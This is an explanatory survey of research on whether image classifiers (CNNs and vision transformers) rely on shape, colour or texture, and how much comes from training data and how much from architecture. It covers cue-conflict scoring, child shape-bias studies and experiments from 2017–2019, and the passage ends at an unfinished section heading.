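# Shape, colour and texture in vision models: what is learned from data and what architecture supplies

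## Shape, colour, texture and what an architecture builds in

Image classification is the task of naming the object in a photograph. Since 2012 the best programs for this task have been neural networks, which turn the pixel values of an image into a category through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure uses example images to set the millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, in these layers. Most networks in use follow one of two designs. Convolutional networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other.

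Both designs reach high accuracy, but accuracy does not measure which visual evidence they use. Since 2017, researchers have tested whether networks rely more on an object's shape, colour or texture, and whether that preference comes from the training images or the network's design.

### Three cues in one lemon

A lemon is yellow and oval, with a blunt point at each end and small pits in its peel. In a set of photographs of only lemons and tomatoes, any one of these properties is enough to sort the pictures. Each is a *cue*, a property of an image from which we can infer the object's category.

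*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. It defines texture as a region whose statistics stay the same wherever one samples it. By that definition, one bottle has a shape, while a photograph packed with bottles is a texture. Plain colour is separate from both, since a greyscale photograph of a lemon still shows the pitted skin but not the yellow. Shape can be local or global. Local shape is a short stretch of contour, such as the point at one end of the lemon, and global shape is the arrangement of all the parts into a whole. A network could detect local shape without global shape, for example by detecting lemon tips without relating one tip to the other.

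For the lemons and tomatoes, rules based on outline, colour or surface all score 100%, and more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish between these rules. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images laid out the same way, but fell to random guessing when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned position. It could equally have learned shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Most people would say shape was the right answer, but nothing in the training images favoured it.

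### Where a preference can come from

Something besides the training examples must determine which rule a network learns. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). This is now usually called *inductive bias*, and the term is not pejorative. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) cites the "no free lunch" theorem as showing that a learner with no preference among functions cannot generalise.

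The architecture is one source. An inductive bias that the design of the network fixes before any training is a *built-in prior*.

Training images are a source of inductive bias in a looser sense. Under Mitchell's definition they are not a bias, because they determine which rules fit. Adding a yellow tomato to the collection, for example, makes the colour rule fail. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless list training data among the components of inductive bias, alongside architecture, objective and optimisation. The distinction is less clear in practice, because one yellow tomato among a million photographs makes the colour rule very slightly less accurate, and a network can go on using it.

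Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, changes the data but reflects a design choice. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) counts it as an inductive bias because someone must know which changes leave an image's category the same. An engineer who randomly recolours images of lemons, for example, has decided that the model should not rely on colour to recognise them.

The objective is the quantity that training minimises. With the usual classification objective, a network that already classifies images correctly by colour can reduce that quantity only slightly by also learning outlines.

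The last factor is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Geirhos and colleagues report that large steps favour simple patterns common to many images, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) adds the starting values of the weights to the list and acknowledges that matching a method to a dataset is still largely trial and error.

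### How a convolutional layer works

A convolutional layer's assumptions are easiest to see by comparison with a fully connected layer, which has no built-in assumptions about images. If the input is a greyscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and the output is a grid of the same size, each output number in a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of all one million pixels, with its own set of weights. The layer therefore has 10¹² weights.

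Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a textbook chapter, gets from there to a convolutional layer with two restrictions. Every output position must use the same weights, so that a weight depends only on how far a pixel lies from the output position and in which direction. About four million weights remain. Then each output may depend only on its immediate neighbourhood. With a window of 3 by 3 pixels, nine weights remain, plus one constant:

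$$H_{i,j} = u + \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} K_{a,b}\,X_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

Here X holds the pixel values, K is the filter with its nine weights, u is the constant, and H is the output, a map of how strongly each spot in the image matches the filter.

A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the filter has nine weights for each colour and sums the 27 products. Since each filter detects one pattern, a layer has many filters. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN used throughout this research, begins with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. According to the layer table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), they turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 maps of 112 by 112. The layer needs 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights. A fully connected layer with the same input and output would need about 121 billion.

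Shared weights produce translation equivariance, which means that if the lemon shifts two pixels to the right, the response in the map also shifts two pixels to the right. A filter that has learned to detect the tip of a lemon in one corner of the image can therefore detect it in the other corners too.

Filters in later layers cover more of the image. A 3 by 3 filter in the second layer takes as input numbers that each summarise 3 by 3 pixels, so it covers 5 by 5 pixels of the original image, and one in the third layer covers 7 by 7. Pooling makes this area grow faster by replacing each small neighbourhood of a map with its maximum or average. The maps become coarser, each number in them depends on more of the image, and small shifts of the object change the numbers less.

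ResNet-50 ends with an extreme case of pooling, averaging each of its last 2,048 maps to a single number. That average retains how strongly a pattern occurred but discards where. As an exercise in Dive into Deep Learning illustrates, a network of this kind cannot identify which of nine cells in a grid contains a digit, at least in the idealised case where image borders have no effect. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not, for the same reason, have taken the position shortcut in the stars and moons example. There, a built-in prior does rule out one of the competing cues.

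### How a vision transformer works

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the ViT in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing a network designed for text as little as possible. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies every patch by the same matrix of weights to obtain a vector, which also has 768 entries in the Base version of the model. Dive into Deep Learning's *Transformers for Vision* points out that this step is a convolution whose filter and step size both equal the patch size. The network adds one more vector to these 196, the class token, from which it later computes its answer.

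The network then adds a position code to each vector, a list of learned numbers specific to that patch's place in the image. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that without this code, the order of the patches would make no difference. A lemon cut into 196 squares and randomly rearranged would be the same input as an intact lemon. The rearrangement would preserve most of the colour and peel texture but destroy the overall outline, so a ViT without position codes would have almost no access to global shape.

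The rest is a stack of identical blocks, each with two parts. In the attention part, the network uses learned weights to compare every patch vector with every other, then converts the results into shares that add up to one. Each patch receives information from all the patches in proportion to those shares. A patch showing one tip of the lemon can use information from the patch showing the other tip in the first block, whereas a CNN needs many layers before a single filter covers both. The second part is a small two-layer network that processes each patch separately. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) stresses that only attention moves information between patches.

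A ViT also needs fewer weights because it applies the same matrices to every patch. In the Base model, each block has about 2.4 million weights in attention and about 4.7 million in the two-layer network, and the twelve blocks make up nearly all of the model's 86 million. A single fully connected layer across all 196 patch vectors would need roughly 23 billion.

The ViT also makes assumptions about space, but fewer than a CNN does, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out. Every layer of a CNN enforces locality, the two-dimensional neighbourhood of pixels and translation equivariance. A ViT uses the two-dimensional layout only when it cuts the image into patches and when its position codes are adjusted for a different image size. The codes otherwise start with no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn it. It apparently does, since Jelassi, Sander and Li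 start from the observation that trained ViTs develop spatially local patterns that nobody built in.

ViTs need more data to learn what CNNs have built in. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs without strong regularisation (measures against memorising the training set), the ViTs of Dosovitskiy and colleagues finished a few percentage points below CNNs of comparable size. When trained on 14 to 300 million images, they matched or beat the CNNs. This is the clearest early case of data substituting for a built-in prior, but it concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether the models relied on shape, colour or texture.

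### Neither design mentions shape or colour

All these priors concern where things are in an image. What a filter responds to depends on its weights, which are set by training. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. If they are positive for red and green and negative for blue, with the same values at all nine positions, the filter responds to yellow. If they are negative in the left column and positive in the right, with the same values for all three colours, it responds to vertical edges regardless of hue. A third set of weights makes it respond to a dark dot with a bright rim, which is roughly what a pit in lemon peel looks like. The architecture permits all three. The same is true of the ViT, where the 768 numbers for a patch include the colour of every pixel and the first matrix can average them or take differences.

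An architecture could still favour texture indirectly. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, suggest that local connections can deprive a CNN of global context and so make it more likely to classify by texture. This is plausible, since a small filter can detect the texture of peel directly, but the network can detect an outline only after many layers have combined the filters' results. Measuring the size of the effect requires experiments that change the network and keep the training the same.

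### Labels, altered images and contrastive pairs

Most of those experiments use ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In supervised training, the network receives a photograph and assigns a probability to each category. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category, and the optimiser changes all the weights slightly to reduce it. The choice of categories matters because ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, observe that telling similarly shaped dogs apart requires texture.

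Networks rarely train on unaltered photographs. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes the usual augmentations. A random flip mirrors the image half of the time. A random crop keeps a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image's area and enlarges it to full size. Colour jitter shifts brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Each augmentation can change how useful a cue is. For example, a crop that keeps 8% of a lemon photograph may show only peel while still being labelled "lemon".

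Self-supervised training does without labels. The version that matters most here is contrastive training, and its best-known form is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The program takes a batch of N photographs and makes two randomly altered views of each. The network turns every view into a vector z, and the objective is to make the two views of one photograph similar to each other and dissimilar to all the rest. For a view i with its partner j the penalty is

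$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty reacts to differences. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, each view has one partner and 8,190 views to stay away from.

This objective has its own colour shortcut. Two crops of the same photograph tend to have similar colour distributions, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. A network could therefore match the crops without learning anything about objects, so the team distorted the colours of the views. To evaluate the result, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output. Raising the distortion from one-eighth strength to full strength increased ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but in supervised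 training the same change lowered it from 77.0% to 75.7%. Because an augmentation can help under one objective and hurt under another, it is risky to attribute a network's preferences to the augmentation or the objective alone.

### Scoring a conflict between cues

An ordinary photograph of a lemon cannot reveal which cue a network used, because all of them lead to "lemon". A *cue conflict* is a test image whose cues point to different categories, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues produced such images by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, and their way of counting the answers became the standard. If S is the number of images that a network assigns to the category of the shape, and T the number that it assigns to the category of the texture, then

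$$\text{score} = \frac{S}{S+T}$$

Suppose a network classifies 1,280 conflict images. It gives the category of the shape for 200, the category of the texture for 600, and some other category for 480. The score is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. The 480 images vanish from the calculation. A network with 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 1,200 others would also score 25%, although it recognised almost nothing. (The published set does have 1,280 images, five for every pairing of 16 shapes with 16 textures. In 80 of them shape and texture belong to the same category, and the analysis leaves those out.)

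Hermann and colleagues therefore also report the two kinds of answer separately. Their standard ResNet-50 gave the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. This yields a score of 19.5%, which excludes the roughly 40% of images for which the model gave neither category. They call a model shape-biased if it scores above 50% and texture-biased if it scores below. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put adults at about 96% and typical networks between 20% and 40%.

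"Shape bias" is an unfortunate name for this quantity because the term already had another meaning. In 2017 Samuel Ritter and colleagues took it from research on how children learn words and used it for a preference for shape over colour. In such a test, a network sees a lemon and has to match it with either a blue lemon or a yellow cup. Since 2019 the term has usually meant a preference for shape over texture, as in the example of the cat with the elephant's skin. The terms *shape-over-colour preference* and *shape-over-texture preference* distinguish the two. A network can have one preference without the other. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier evidence that CNNs trained on ImageNet prefer shape to colour, and their own measurements show that such networks prefer texture to shape.

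## 2017–2018: the first tests set shape against colour

The first such tests on modern networks came from child psychology, because children learning words, like networks, see examples that fit several rules. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous in 1960 by imagining a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "animal" or "white thing", and the linguist can't tell which from one example. Children learn words anyway, so something must narrow their guesses about what a word means.

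### Children and the dax

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden object and told them, "This is a dax." They then asked which of several other objects were also daxes. *Known and Novel Noun Extensions* (Yoshida and Smith, 2003) reports that the children extended the name to every object of the same shape, even one made of metal mesh or one a hundred times larger. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias. The experiment tested shape against size and material, and later versions added colour.

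Yoshida and Smith explain that children learn the habit from words. Most of the first 300 nouns children learn name things that share a shape. A child first learns rules about single categories, such as that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. These rules are called first-order generalisations. The child can then draw a second-order generalisation from many such rules, that things with the same name usually have the same shape. This rule also applies to words the child has never heard before.

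Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested this account with sixteen 17-month-olds. Children of that age do not yet reliably extend names by shape. Eight of them came to weekly play sessions for seven weeks and learned four invented names. Each name applied to two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture.

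In the first-order test, the experimenter held up one of the training objects, named it and asked for another. The child chose among three new objects, one matching in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the shape match 88% of the time. The second-order test worked the same way but used an unfamiliar object and an unfamiliar name, and the trained children chose the shape match 70% of the time. The eight untrained children chose it 36% of the time in the first test and 34% in the second, about what guessing would give.

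A follow-up with 24 children tested whether the names mattered. One group had the original training and chose shape for 65% of the unfamiliar names. A second group played with the same objects without hearing names and chose shape for 32%. A third group learned two names that followed colour and two that followed texture. These children extended each learned name by the right property, but chose shape for only 34% of the unfamiliar names. The general habit therefore appeared only when children heard names and all the names followed shape.

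These groups had only eight children each, and the training does not always produce a general habit of extending names by shape. Zuniga-Montanez and Krott (2024), in *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities*, used the same design with 14 children who spoke few words for their age. Those who received the shape training extended the taught names by shape, but did not do so with unfamiliar names.

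### The test applied to a network

*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a version of this test to Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet. Each test used three images: a probe, one that matched the probe in shape but not colour, and one that matched it in colour but not shape.

Linda Smith supplied photographs of objects from her laboratory's experiments with children. The objects formed ten triplets, each photographed on five backgrounds, for 50 in total. One of the paper's authors collected 30 more triplets from Google Image Search in about two days, choosing probes that were unlikely to appear in ImageNet. In one, the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork, and the colour match is a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings).

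Inception has outputs only for ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so it cannot label anything a "dax". Ritter and colleagues instead took the list of numbers that the network computes just before it assigns probabilities to categories. If h(x) is this list for an image x, the procedure compares two distances, one from the probe's list to that of the shape match and one to that of the colour match. The probe receives the label of whichever is nearer. The strength of the preference is the fraction of probes that receive the label of the shape match:

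$$B_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,d\big(h(\hat{x}_k),h(x_{s,k})\big) < d\big(h(\hat{x}_k),h(x_{c,k})\big)\right]$$

Here n is the number of triplets, d is the distance, and the subscripts s and c mark the shape match and the colour match. The bracket counts as 1 when the shape match is nearer and as 0 otherwise. A score above 0.5 indicates a preference for shape over colour. Unlike the later score for shape against texture, this one leaves no images out, because the procedure allows only two answers. The procedure also produces an answer even when neither match is close to the probe.

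| | Psychologists' images | Photographs from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained Inception | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 15 Inception networks, start of training (mean) | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| The same 15 networks, end of training (mean) | 0.628 | 0.958 |
| Matching network | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The pre-trained network chose the shape match in 34 of the 50 laboratory triplets and 29 of the 30 from the web. The 50 triplets contain only ten sets of objects, so the first figure is less precise than it looks. Ritter and colleagues attribute the gap between the scores to the image sets, one of which has more varied backgrounds and the other more varied objects. Another possible reason is that the shape match can be the same kind of object. The black tuning fork, for example, may resemble the silver one in surface and small details as well as in outline. A high score on such triplets shows that the network did not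 choose by colour, but it is weaker evidence that the network chose by overall shape.

Given this result, Ritter and colleagues advised caution when building a fruit classifier on top of such a network, because colour often defines a fruit better than shape does.

### Fifteen networks with the same design and data

To test how stable the preference was, the team trained 15 Inception networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights. Early in training, the average score was slightly below one half on the psychologists' images, indicating a preference for colour, and slightly above it on the web photographs, indicating a preference for shape. A shape preference then emerged on both sets, long before the networks had finished learning to classify.

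The final scores differed between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.049 on the psychologists' images and 0.037 on the web photographs. Ritter and colleagues call this strong variability, but it amounts to two or three triplets out of 50 in the first set and about one out of 30 in the second. The score of a single network also fluctuated during training, by up to three standard deviations.

All 15 networks reached almost the same classification accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and shape preference was 0.15 on one image set and −0.06 on the other, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accuracy therefore did not indicate which of these networks relied more on shape. All 15 had the same architecture and training images, so those two factors together did not fully determine the preference.

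The team also tested matching networks, which learn to label a new image by comparing it with a few labelled examples. Training reassigns the labels to different categories after every step, so the network has to learn to compare images rather than memorise what each label means. Each matching network took as input the features computed by an Inception network, whose weights stayed fixed. All 45 matching networks had nearly the same preference as the Inception network that supplied their input, and kept it throughout training. A model built on a pre-trained network may therefore inherit that network's preference between cues, even when the new part is trained on a different task.

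Ritter and colleagues saw a parallel with child development, because the networks' shape preference grew early in training and older children had been reported to show a stronger shape bias than younger ones. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a later meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirms that children have the bias but finds no reliable change with age. It also finds very large differences between studies and signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the published one.

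Ritter and colleagues regard biases such as this preference as "properties of an architecture and dataset synthesized together by an optimization procedure". On this view, the preference comes partly from how ImageNet's labels relate to its images and partly from how the architecture picks up those relations. An engineer who wants a different preference could change the dataset or the architecture, or train several networks and keep the one that behaves best. The view is reasonable, but their experiments could not show how much each factor contributes, because they used one image-processing architecture and one training set.

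### Labels that follow shape

A toddler typically develops a shape bias with at most 50 to 100 object words, far fewer than ImageNet's categories. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) therefore examined how little data a network needs to develop one. Feinman and Lake copied the toddler experiment, including both tests, and controlled every property of the training objects.

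Feinman and Lake's simplest objects were rows of 60 zeros and ones rather than images, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. Objects with the same name always had the same shape pattern, while the colour and texture patterns were shuffled among the names. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units between the input and the names. To test it, they compared the hidden-layer values for an example object with those for a shape match, a colour match and a texture match, and counted the most similar as the network's choice.

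Before training, the network matched objects by shape in 35% of second-order trials, by colour in 33% and by texture in 32%, as expected when all three cues have the same format. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it matched by shape in 80%. With only two categories, it needed six examples of each to reach 71%. Feinman and Lake counted 70% or more as a substantial shape bias. Smith's toddlers reached 70% after learning four names with two objects each, though they also had 17 months of experience outside the laboratory.

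The simple network is the easiest place to see how labels teach this preference. Suppose every "wif" has the same shape, but one is red and another is blue. A weight that connects redness to "wif" helps with the red one and is useless or harmful for the blue one, whereas a weight on the shape inputs helps with both, so training strengthens the shape weights. Feinman and Lake also penalised large weights, which tends to shrink connections that do little to reduce the network's errors. They found this penalty critical when the training set was small. More examples also help, because they make it less likely that a colour goes with one name by chance.

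The preference carries over to new objects because the network receives their shapes through the same 20 inputs. Two objects with the same shape produce similar values in the hidden layer even if the network has never seen that shape, which is the second-order generalisation. Feinman and Lake checked this by changing one object's pattern bit by bit, and found that changing the shape bits altered the hidden-layer values far more than changing the colour bits.

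This network received shape information directly, through 20 inputs reserved for it. A second experiment instead used images of coloured polygons on a white background, so the network had to extract shape from pixels. It was a small CNN with two convolutional layers of five filters each. It needed more data than the first network, but passed 70% with only 48 images, six from each of eight categories. ImageNet has 1.3 million images, but the small CNN had an easier task, because its training labels followed shape perfectly and its test objects were plain polygons.

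Feinman and Lake also trained the CNN on names that followed colour. It developed a colour preference, scoring 73% after training on only three examples of each of two categories. They explain that a single pixel can reveal an object's colour, while shape depends on the relations among many pixels. In the shape-trained network, each first-layer filter had the same weights for red, green and blue, so it was insensitive to hue, while in the colour-trained network the weights differed across the three colours.

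In both cases the labels determined which cue the network learned to prefer. But they do not explain why six images were enough for colour when the smallest successful set for shape had 48. That difference must come from the images and how the network processes them.

Children's early vocabularies are more mixed than these training sets, so a final experiment taught 20 CNNs names for shapes, colours and textures together, with 60% of the names referring to shape. During early training, networks whose shape choices increased more also learned more shape names, with a correlation of 0.76. An earlier study of eight children found a corresponding correlation of 0.81. These correlations do not show whether growing attention to shape speeds up name learning or results from it.

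### What remained untested

Ritter and colleagues tested shape only against colour, and they did not report a separate score for untrained networks. Feinman and Lake also included texture and tested an untrained CNN, which chose shape in 38% of trials, colour in 42% and texture in 20%. They had deliberately avoided an initial preference for shape by storing texture in a fourth channel, separate from red, green and blue. When they drew the texture into the colour channels, as in an ordinary photograph, an untrained network already preferred shape. They report this only in a footnote, without figures, but it means that the starting preference depends on how the images present each cue.

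Neither study isolated the effect of architecture. Feinman and Lake used two designs, but gave one rows of bits and the other images, so any difference in results could come from the design or the input. Their experiments show that labels organised by shape can create a shape preference. Testing whether ImageNet's labels did so in Inception would require training the same network on differently labelled photographs.

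Researchers have since extended these tests to vision-language models, which process images and text together, in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) and *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026). For image classifiers, the more important omission was texture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) suggests that the early networks may have appeared to favour shape because the tests compared shape only with colour.

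## 2018–2019: the finding that convolutional networks follow texture

Before 2018, many researchers believed that CNNs recognise objects by shape. They thought that early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this view with experiments that compared three ImageNet-trained CNNs with people.

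Kubilius and colleagues tested convolutional networks on drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as black silhouettes. The networks named 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower on the greyscale drawings and another 30 points lower on the silhouettes, but still far above chance. Another test used nine invented shapes that varied in proportions (tall, square or wide) and contour (spiky, smooth or blocky). People group such shapes by contour, and the networks' final layers did the same. They concluded that CNNs "genuinely learn some abstract shape representations".

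But a silhouette has no surface pattern to compete with its shape. Good results on silhouettes show that a network can use shape, but not whether it does so when the surface is also visible. These tests also don't separate local from global shape, since a short stretch of contour is enough to tell a spiky object from a smooth one.

### Glass animals and jagged hammers

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested two ImageNet-trained CNNs, AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19. They recorded each network's first choice and whether the correct category was among its five most probable out of 1,000 (top-five accuracy).

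Baker and colleagues first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its top three choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". When they compared only the probabilities of the two competing categories, texture was ahead in 23 images and shape in 17, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) later summarised this experiment as showing that the networks classified by texture, which is a stronger conclusion than these counts support.

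Shape was ahead for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals, a difference that the totals do not show. Baker and colleagues suggest that training may have made texture less important for manufactured objects, because a sofa can have any fabric while leopards all have similar fur. An animal's outline also changes with its pose. Another possible explanation is that tools have distinctive small parts, such as the claw of a hammer. The same trained network produced both results, so a single figure for a network's preference averages over categories that may behave differently.

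The next images had shapes that people recognise easily but lacked the objects' normal surfaces. Neither network's first choice was right for any of 20 glass figurines. VGG-19 had the correct answer in its top five for only a shark and a grand piano, and AlexNet never did. VGG-19's first choice for a glass goose was "web site". Neither network's first choice was right for any of 40 outline drawings either, and each had the correct answer in its top five for at most two. "Envelope" appeared in VGG-19's top five for 19 of the drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white.

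The networks did better on plain black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right answer in its top five for 20 of 40 and AlexNet for 15, roughly matching the results of Kubilius and colleagues. But when the same silhouettes were white on black, the count fell to 7, and in red on white it was 9. A red cannon was labelled "fire engine". The contours were identical in all three versions, so even this success depended partly on the surface.

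The last experiment tested local and global shape separately, using six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin). In one version, the team rearranged the parts of each silhouette, which kept most short stretches of contour but destroyed the overall form. VGG-19 still ranked the correct object among its top five answers for all but one of the images, while people who saw each image for one second named only 23% correctly. In the other version, the team kept the overall form but gave the contour a sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these correctly, while VGG-19 recognised none and gave answers that included poodles and curly-coated retrievers.

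Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have access to local shape but "do not appear to represent global shape at all". Six images and one network are limited evidence for such a strong claim. Rearranging the parts did cut the probability of the right answer by more than half on average, and a sawtooth edge is itself a conspicuous local pattern. Still, the contrast with people is striking. The team left open whether different training could teach a CNN to use global shape, but suspected it could not.

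### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues began with similar tests. Four ImageNet-trained CNNs recognised photographs of objects about as well as people did, in colour and in greyscale, but did much worse on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues noted that the networks had not been trained on drawings, so they might fail on them only because the images were unfamiliar. A fairer test needed images that resemble photographs and contain both shape and texture cues.

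Style transfer, in the version that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016, makes such images. It needs a photograph of a cat, a close-up of elephant skin and a trained CNN. From the cat, the program keeps the CNN's maps at a fairly late layer, which record where each pattern occurs. From the skin, it keeps only how strongly each pair of filters responds together, summed over all positions:

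$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

Here F with subscripts i and p is the response of filter i at position p. The sum discards position, so G captures the skin's texture but not its layout. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until its maps resemble those of the cat image and its G resembles that of the skin image. The result looks like a cat with a wrinkled grey hide.

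ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby and the image of skin alone an 81% probability of being an Indian elephant. It gave the combined image a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. Almost all the remaining probability went to a lemur and a black swan, and practically none went to any kind of cat.

The full test used 16 categories: five animals (cats, dogs, bears, elephants and birds), five vehicles (cars, trucks, boats, bicycles and aeroplanes) and six household objects (knives, bottles, ovens, clocks, chairs and keyboards). The team collected ten object images and three texture images for each category. For manufactured things, the texture image often showed many copies of the same object. The team kept only source images that all four networks classified correctly, so if a network classified a combined image by its texture, the reason could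 not be that it was unable to recognise the original object.

Ten people judged all 1,280 combined images. In each trial they looked at a small square, then saw the image for 200 milliseconds (the figure in the paper's appendix; the main text gives 300), then visual noise, which limits further processing in the brain. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16.

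Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks were trained on ImageNet, so the 26-point spread between them must come from something other than the dataset, such as their design or the details of their training. In a control experiment, other participants were told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but they still often chose the shape.

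The preference for texture also appeared in deeper, wider and more compact CNNs than these four, and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. It was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues created the conflict by filling silhouettes with texture, as Baker and colleagues had done. This fits the near tie in the earlier experiment and suggests that the size of the preference depends on how the images are made. In later criticism, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that style transfer can carry shape over from the texture image, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

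### Classifying from small patches

One explanation for the preference is that texture is enough to classify ImageNet images. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this by building a network that cannot use global shape. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines the feature maps at a single position and takes in no neighbours, so each value in the final feature maps depends on only a small patch of the image. Brendel and Bethge built versions with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels on a side.

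A BagNet computes a list of features f for each patch x and converts it into evidence for every category. The score for category c is the average of that evidence over all P patches:

$$\text{score}_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

The weights w for a category are the same at every position in the image, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect. Brendel and Bethge remark that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

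BagNet with 17×17-pixel patches reached 80.5% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet. With 33×33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the image, it reached 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. A model can therefore classify most ImageNet images correctly without relating distant parts of an object to each other.

The patches most useful for identifying the tench, a large fish, showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold up their catch. Lettering helped the network identify book jackets. Fingers and letters are not strictly textures, so BagNets show that global shape is not needed to classify ImageNet images, but they do not show that texture alone can replace it.

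BagNets show only that a network can classify images from small patches, and an ordinary CNN might still use global shape. Brendel and Bethge therefore tested standard networks for the same behaviour. When they scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise. Image regions more than about 30 pixels apart also affected VGG-16's answer almost independently. Deeper networks, including ResNet-50, depended more on combinations of distant regions, and the scrambling program does not work on them. The evidence that a standard network behaves like a bag of patches is therefore much stronger for VGG-16 than for the deeper networks.

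### Making texture useless

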